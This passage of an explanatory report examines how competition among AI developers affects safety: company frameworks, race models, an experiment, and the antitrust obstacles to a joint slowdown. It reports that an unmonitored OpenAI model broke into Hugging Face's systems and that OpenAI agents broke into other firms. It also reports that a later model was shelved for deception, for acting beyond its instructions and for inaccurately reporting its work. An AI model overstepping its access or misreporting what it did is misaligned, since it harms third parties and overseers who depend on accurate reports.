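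A less-noticed passage in the framework says that when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. A rival's carelessness can therefore influence an ordinary release decision, and the rule about a public announcement does not clearly apply in such cases.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. In the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer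 commits to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem, arguing that if one developer pauses to add safeguards and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite acknowledged that the old policy had given people the impression of a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

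The July 2026 version still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. The promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
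| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Competition puts the most pressure on safety in that case, and Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay. It does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table doesn't cover, and in November 2026 it delayed training its next model. Anthropic reasons honestly about the limits of what one company can achieve, but every other developer can use the same reasoning and cite Anthropic as the competitor that won't stop.

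The rewrite also added a requirement that Anthropic publish reports on the risks of its models and explain in them whether it believes the benefits justify those risks. The company aims to have independent experts review the reports. These measures make its decisions easier to criticize, but they don't require it to wait.

Google also takes competitors' safeguards into account. Under the April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers what similar models can already do when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are as capable and have few safeguards. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the passage does not require Google to announce when it relies on this argument or to stay ahead of the weakest competitor. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls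 the new version an improvement overall but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Google's argument is somewhat reasonable for a danger such as a biological weapon, because a terrorist needs only one model that will help. Even then, it fails if several companies use it at once, since each would be citing the others as its justification. It would make no sense for a harm like emotional dependence, because a second harmful chatbot with different users would harm more people. The three companies' frameworks mostly deal with catastrophes, so a regulator shouldn't copy this reasoning into rules for companion chatbots.

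### The model OpenAI did not release

The best evidence that testing did not simply keep getting shorter comes from the second half of 2026. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI then paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold.

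OpenAI also began checking its strongest models continuously for dangerous activity, during training and when they use tools. The checks add about 20 percent to the computing power required. That is a large expense for a company that buys as much computing power as OpenAI does, and a rival that skips such monitoring can spend the same money on a better model.

The break-in was one reason OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework. In 2025, the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the highest risk level, "Critical". But it announced the rewrite only in August 2026, after concluding that its upcoming Astra model might already have reached that level for cyberattacks. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, its first "Critical" rating for a model, and said the model needed stronger safeguards. It released GPT-6 Astra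 later that month.

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On September 28 the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had canceled the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the scope of a task and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

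In May 2025, after the flattery episode, OpenAI acknowledged that it had mostly used its deception tests to track progress, not to block releases, and promised to change that. Sixteen months later, it gave up a planned release largely because of deception, although no law required it to. This shows that a company in a close race can still act on a bad test result.

But the decision was easier for OpenAI than it would be for a company that had fallen behind its rivals and had no recent scandal. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a leading product to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. After the July break-in, it also had to worry about regulators and lawsuits if another model misbehaved.

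In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This is plausible given the canceled model and the pause in training, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so while state officials are suing it over rushed testing. Outsiders may soon be able to check more claims like this. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organizations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules that cover what they may publish and how to settle disputes.

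## Models and an experiment on racing and safety

OpenAI shortened its safety tests in 2024 and 2025 but canceled a release over bad test results in 2026, so a company can care about safety and still sometimes sacrifice it for speed. Years before ChatGPT, three researchers at OpenAI argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and that preventing this might require the companies to solve a collective-action problem. Economists have since turned the argument into mathematical models, several of them in 2026.

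### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each built a new chatbot. Each can release it now or test it for two more months. All the numbers here are invented. If both release at the same time, each earns $50 million. If only one releases now, it earns $80 million and the other earns $20 million.

Releasing now also lowers a company's payoff by 25. Of this, 10 is the expected cost of lawsuits and repairs. The other 15 is what the company's managers would give up to avoid harming users, so they care more about the harm than about the lawsuits. The table shows each company's payoff, with A's listed first.

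| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50, 50 | 20, 55 |
| **A releases now** | 55, 20 | 25, 25 |

If B tests, A gets 50 by testing and 55 by releasing now. If B releases now, A gets 20 by testing and 25 by releasing now. A therefore does better by releasing now whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release now and get 25 each, half of what each would get if both tested. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own choice.

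The companies race whether or not their managers care about users' safety, but managers who care are worse off as a result. If they didn't care at all, the race would leave each company with 40 instead of 25. Managers who care therefore have more to gain from an agreement that binds both companies.

In this game, a company gains 30 by being first and loses 25 by rushing. Testing becomes the better choice once the loss is larger than the gain. A fine of 10 for releasing without the extra tests would raise the loss to 35. A would then get 50 by testing and 45 by releasing now if B tests, or 20 and 15 if B releases now, so both companies would test and neither would pay the fine. But if the regulator caught only one offender in four, the fine would have to be more than 20 to work.

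A smaller prize for being first has the same effect. Suppose users could easily move their saved conversations to another chatbot, so that the first company earned only 70 and the second earned 30. Being first would then be worth 20, less than the cost of rushing, and both companies would test without any fine.

The game leaves out a lot. Harm to the public counts only as far as it leads to lawsuits or troubles the managers. The companies also choose only once, whereas real companies release many models and can respond to what their rivals did last time.

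### The 2013 model

Formal models of AI races largely go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

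A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because it matters who wins only if the AI doesn't cause a disaster. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by 0.01, but only if this team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. Each team therefore chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

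With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the probability rises to 80 percent. A team gains as much from cutting safety when it has four rivals as when it has one, but it is less likely to win and therefore less likely to cause the disaster that its own cut makes possible. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety.

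More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with *μ* and *e* equal to 1, this knowledge raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. A leader that is far ahead can be careful, but one with a rival close behind has to cut safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. If its lead is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1.

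The 2013 model has a single winner, which fits a race to build a decisive technology better than it fits the chatbot market. Google released Bard almost four months after ChatGPT and is still one of the leading AI companies.

### Why more companies can mean more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable, and that AGI could cause a catastrophe that hurts every company, whichever one built it. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

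In this model, dividing the same total resources among more companies leads them to spend a larger share on speed. The reason is probably similar to that in the 2013 model. A company with nine equal rivals is unlikely to be the one that builds AGI, so its safety spending will usually make no difference, while spending on speed directly improves its odds. This complicates competition policy, which normally treats more competitors as good for the public.

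When there are more than a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Another invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it if all goes well, every company loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. The winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, and a company that loses the race can expect −0.4 × 200 = −80. Each company would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave it with 0. But if a rival will build it anyway, a company is better off winning the race (−20) than losing it (−80).

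In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda says the companies race "because other firms are racing". According to the article, this could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions, and why some of them ask for common rules. This behavior is consistent with the model, but an executive who thinks the risk is small and wants to sound responsible could behave the same way.

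In the model, limits on computing power always delay AGI. They make it less dangerous when it arrives if there are many companies, but can make it more dangerous if there are few, because with more resources those companies would have spent more on safety as well as on speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That would be hard to apply, since nobody knows the number at which the effect reverses in the real industry, and a regulator that guessed wrong would make AGI more dangerous.

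Economists disagree about whether more competitors always make a race riskier. Polborn, one of the three economists, had reached a different result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In his model, players push a risky activity toward an unknown threshold, beyond which it threatens all the players' survival. The danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Governments should therefore be cautious about using either model to argue for or against mergers.

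### Companies that can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, slowing down to let safety research catch up is an equilibrium, and racing forever is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

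In this middle range, both companies would prefer that both go slowly, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too, and that small loss is enough to keep the race going.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result. In the 2013 model, each team chooses only once, so it can use information about its rivals to compete but not to punish them later. AI companies release new models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption of repeated choices is more realistic, and their result supports making companies disclose what their internal models can do.

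But the companies in their model hold back only because a disaster would ruin them both. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide can be a disaster for the family and harm its maker without hurting the maker's rivals, so rivals have no similar reason to restrain each other over such harms.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a rule that sets the same research pace for three companies would slow a race between them. The companies advance from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when they race, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the rule, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 percent.

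Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose that speed. Neither number is a finding, so the paper shows how much a common rule could achieve if the scenario were right. Gan also finds that a single company adopting the slower pace achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a company that credibly commits to caution, but they also expect the commitment to help only because rivals respond.

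### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time. A safe move took a player 1 step forward and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also immediately earned 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe move. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

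A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game if they had made unsafe moves. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player's own risk was that maximum multiplied by the fraction of their moves that were unsafe. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had played unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings.

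These rules make it very tempting to play unsafe. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose safe get 59 units each, and two who always choose unsafe get 6.8 each on average. But a player who makes one unsafe move against an opponent who always plays safe wins the race and gets about 99 on average.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time after the first round, and their choice of gamble did not significantly predict unsafe play.

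The researchers added the group with a 10 percent maximum after seeing that people weren't behaving as the original model predicted. Players in that group chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference between the groups, but the reported averages are clear.) South Africans made up 69 percent of this group but only 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent maximum. The difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for nationality, other personal characteristics and the course of the game.

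The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data. This makes it easier to mistake chance for a real effect. The clearest pattern was that people played unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. For a player whose own last move had been safe, the coefficient was 0.607, which means the odds of playing unsafe were multiplied by *e*^0.607 (*e* is about 2.718), or about 1.83. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a player would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe, an unsafe move by the opponent would raise it to about 65 percent.

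The effect is smaller in the type of analysis the researchers registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game. The coefficient there is 0.282, which would raise the same player's chance from 50 to about 57 percent, and it narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. That analysis may be too strict, though, since a pair becomes reckless partly because its members copy each other.

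The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about 34 percent. This result is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round move. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern nearly disappears or reverses.

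To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population that copies successful strategies. With strong imitation, players who are always unsafe do best when the maximum risk is 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent it is to start safe and then copy. The simulation shows how imitation could spread unsafe play, but the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people had played, so it isn't an independent test.

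The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would have required a comparison group playing alone for the same rewards. The researchers also didn't assign the opponents' moves at random, so the link between one player's move and the next player's response doesn't prove cause and effect. An unsafe move endangered only the player who made it, while a careless AI company can hurt millions of other people.

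Companies also differ from these players in that they have boards, lawyers and safety teams, and they decide over months with billions of dollars at stake. The experiment is still useful because it shows that people can respond to a rival's haste even in a game worth a few pounds, against a stranger they will never meet. Executives are probably not completely immune to the same pressure, but we can't use the size of the effect in the game to estimate how many weeks of testing a company would cut.

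### When markets reward safety

Some people expect competition to make AI safer. Anthropic has popularized the idea of a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can lead the industry while prioritizing safety, and its rivals feel pressure to do the same. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that this sometimes works. Customers get upset when a model is unreliable, and once one company finds a fix, its rivals have to find one too.

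The two-company game can include this idea. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a model in which customers may discover that a developer ignored safety and refuse to use its product. Suppose a company that releases now has a 15 percent chance of losing its customers this way and, for simplicity, that its rival gains none of them. Expected earnings from releasing now fall from 80 to 68 if the rival tests, and from 50 to 42.5 if the rival also rushes. After subtracting the cost of 25, the company is left with 43 or 17.5, less than the 50 or 20 it would get from testing, so both companies test. The pessimists and the optimists can agree on how the game works and disagree only about how much a careless company stands to lose.

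*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes the most detailed case for the optimists. In Tsoy's model, one developer sells access to a language model to several competing operators, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. An operator loses money when its chatbot gives bad legal advice or insults someone. Making the chatbot safer lowers the operator's costs, so it can take business from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads operators to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

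The developer has weaker incentives and may invest too little in safety, because this work benefits every operator but the developer can't capture all of that benefit through its fees. This is a serious limitation, because operators that rent a model often can't correct faults in its training. Tsoy also considers only ordinary errors that more safety training can reduce, not catastrophes.

Markets reward safety best when customers suffer the harm themselves, notice it quickly and can easily switch to another product. An assistant that deletes a customer's files meets all three conditions. A flattering companion chatbot may not, because its users can enjoy the behavior that harms them. The users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it.

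Harm to outsiders is another weak point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of intimate images that people create with AI without the subject's consent. A victim who has never used the product can't punish the company by leaving. The report also notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread among many people, appear late or are difficult to trace.

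Reputation can help when customers lack information about a product's safety. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) summarizes research in which this effect weakens as the number of companies grows or their products become more alike. Competition can also make testing more expensive per user. If a test costs $10 million, a company with 10 million users pays $1 per user, while a company with 1 million users pays $10.

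Liability can make companies pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what they own. A company worth $10 billion loses everything whether it causes $10 billion or $1 trillion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Lawfare says victims bear the rest of the loss, and argues that the rewards for being first make the problem worse.

Even a well-designed liability rule may not stop a race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release an AI product immediately or test it privately first. The right amount of liability for a company without rivals depends on how much its customers benefit. If they gain $3 for every $1 of its profit, it should pay for a quarter of any harm, because it receives only a quarter of the benefits and would be too cautious if it had to pay for all the harm.

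With two companies, each may still release its product too early because it wants an advantage over the other. This is more likely when their technologies are similar. If one product turns out to be safe, the other probably is too, so a company that waits will face a strong rival with a head start. Some companies may also rush only because they expect others to, which Choi and colleagues call "fear of missing out".

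Competition can also delay releases in this model. When private testing reveals little and the technologies are similar, a company may prefer to wait and learn from its rival's mistakes. If both wait, neither releases its product, even when both would earn more combined profit by releasing early. Google's years of holding back LaMDA look a little like this, but ChatGPT's success quickly led Google to stop waiting. Choi and colleagues conclude that governments may need to regulate releases directly when they can't reduce the advantage of being first.

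### What experts expect from the race

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that AI developers or governments race for an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

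The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous AI capabilities and higher than any of the other 22 risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics if governments and organizations added no new safeguards, compared with 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities.

These numbers summarize opinions and don't measure how often races cause disasters. The threshold for a catastrophe is also uneven, since either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion would count. Alphabet lost about that much market value in a day after Bard's mistake about a telescope, though the experts presumably had worse losses in mind. The risks also overlap. If a company in a race released a model that helped someone build a weapon, an expert could reasonably have counted the result under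 competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities or weapons. Many panelists are also among the study's authors, who include Han, the co-author of the experiment.

The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. Assuming practical safeguards, they put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 5 to 10 percent, but their estimate for dangerous capabilities remained above 10 percent.

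## Companies that ask for a joint slowdown

Companies in a race may all prefer a common limit that none of them would adopt alone. In 2026 several leading AI developers began asking for such a limit. It would apply to the development of new frontier models, so people could keep using the chatbots already on the market.

### From an offer to a petition

Anthropic began asking for a joint slowdown on June 4, when Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned in its *When AI Builds Itself* that AI might become able to design and train its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's model Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the company's new code, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. As models speed up the development of their successors, people have less time to find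 out what is wrong with each one.

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. For a pause to be worthwhile, well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. The developers would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. A single company could pause immediately, but Favaro and Clark thought this would mainly change who was in the lead.

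Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer at the time, because nobody had built the systems for checking compliance. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that a few days before the offer, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Scientific American noted that skeptics could read such warnings as a business strategy.

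On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman later said that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which later reached 1,386 signatures. The signers see a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it, and they write that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to create the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools might include ways to detect secret training runs.

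The petition does not ask anyone to slow down now. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this made it easier to sign, because people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that one was needed yet. The signers include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

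In an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed the petition, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The count used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce, and many of the employees who didn't sign may never have been asked. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, criticized the petition for playing down the danger. He argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed this much about whether it was safe.

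### Amodei's plan

On September 4, lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier models called on developers to agree immediately on a common pacing framework, according to a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026). Eight days later, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

The first step is to give outside evaluators, such as METR, nearly the same access as employees, so that they can check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as possible.

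Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for one, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to show how a capable AI might deceive people or evade control. He considers current models a "gold mine" for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. He estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. His argument is reasonable for deception and cyberattacks, but Bing Chat's behavior in February 2023 had already given researchers plenty to study in ordinary conversations.

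Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so a slowdown could hurt its business.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30 Amodei announced steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for its rivals. It had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers a thief would need to run a copy. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay.

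After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants a law that would require all frontier developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from the group's modeling of AI progress, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

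The number is small mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers would get 7 percent more done each day with the new model than with the old one. In a six-week (42-day) delay, they would lose 42 × 0.07, or about 3 days of progress. They can also use the extra time to improve the delayed model's design.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, because it applies to each new frontier model and delays that model's help in building the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made separate estimates with the AI Futures Project's latest model. The table's first two columns of estimates are Lifland's medians, and the last gives Gould and Bostock's results for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

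| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling, so their rough agreement doesn't show that the modeling is right. Lifland also stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. But the basic reasoning is sound because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

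Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks could be enough for Anthropic to lose its lead but barely change when the industry as a whole develops something dangerous. Better protection against theft would also be valuable, even if it didn't delay any capability. But these steps are very small compared with the year or two that Amodei himself hoped to gain. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

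Anthropic's position also seems to have shifted since June, when Favaro and Clark wrote that the company would probably join a verified pause. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He still wants to slow down, but a rival could reasonably ask whether Anthropic's offer of a joint pause still stands.

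### The antitrust obstacle

A joint slowdown could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an antitrust law from 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them, and an agreement to limit output is a classic example. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products.

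Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

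The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stop work on it, and that other developers stop work on similar models. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and a high risk if they sign an agreement. As a compromise, each company could make a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Separate contracts would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

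Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but they also help prove that the companies made an agreement. A pause without them would be safer legally but would give each company little reason to trust the others. Economic models of repeated races suggest that restraint is easier to sustain when companies can see what their rivals are doing.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the executives' public replies to Amodei and the July petition.

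According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. This weakens their use of the petition, which asks the government to act. Public support for an essay is also weak evidence of an agreement unless the companies settled on what each would do. The suit may still discourage the companies from discussing a slowdown, since anything they write to each other could become evidence. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny might deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

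Amodei had anticipated the problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for a waiver, Huamani reported. He is right about much of this work, because companies can improve their own tests without permission. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a waiver would matter for an agreement on pace, which Amodei's second step requires.

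Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration was hostile to the idea. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree on limits. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, which is more than Amodei had publicly requested.

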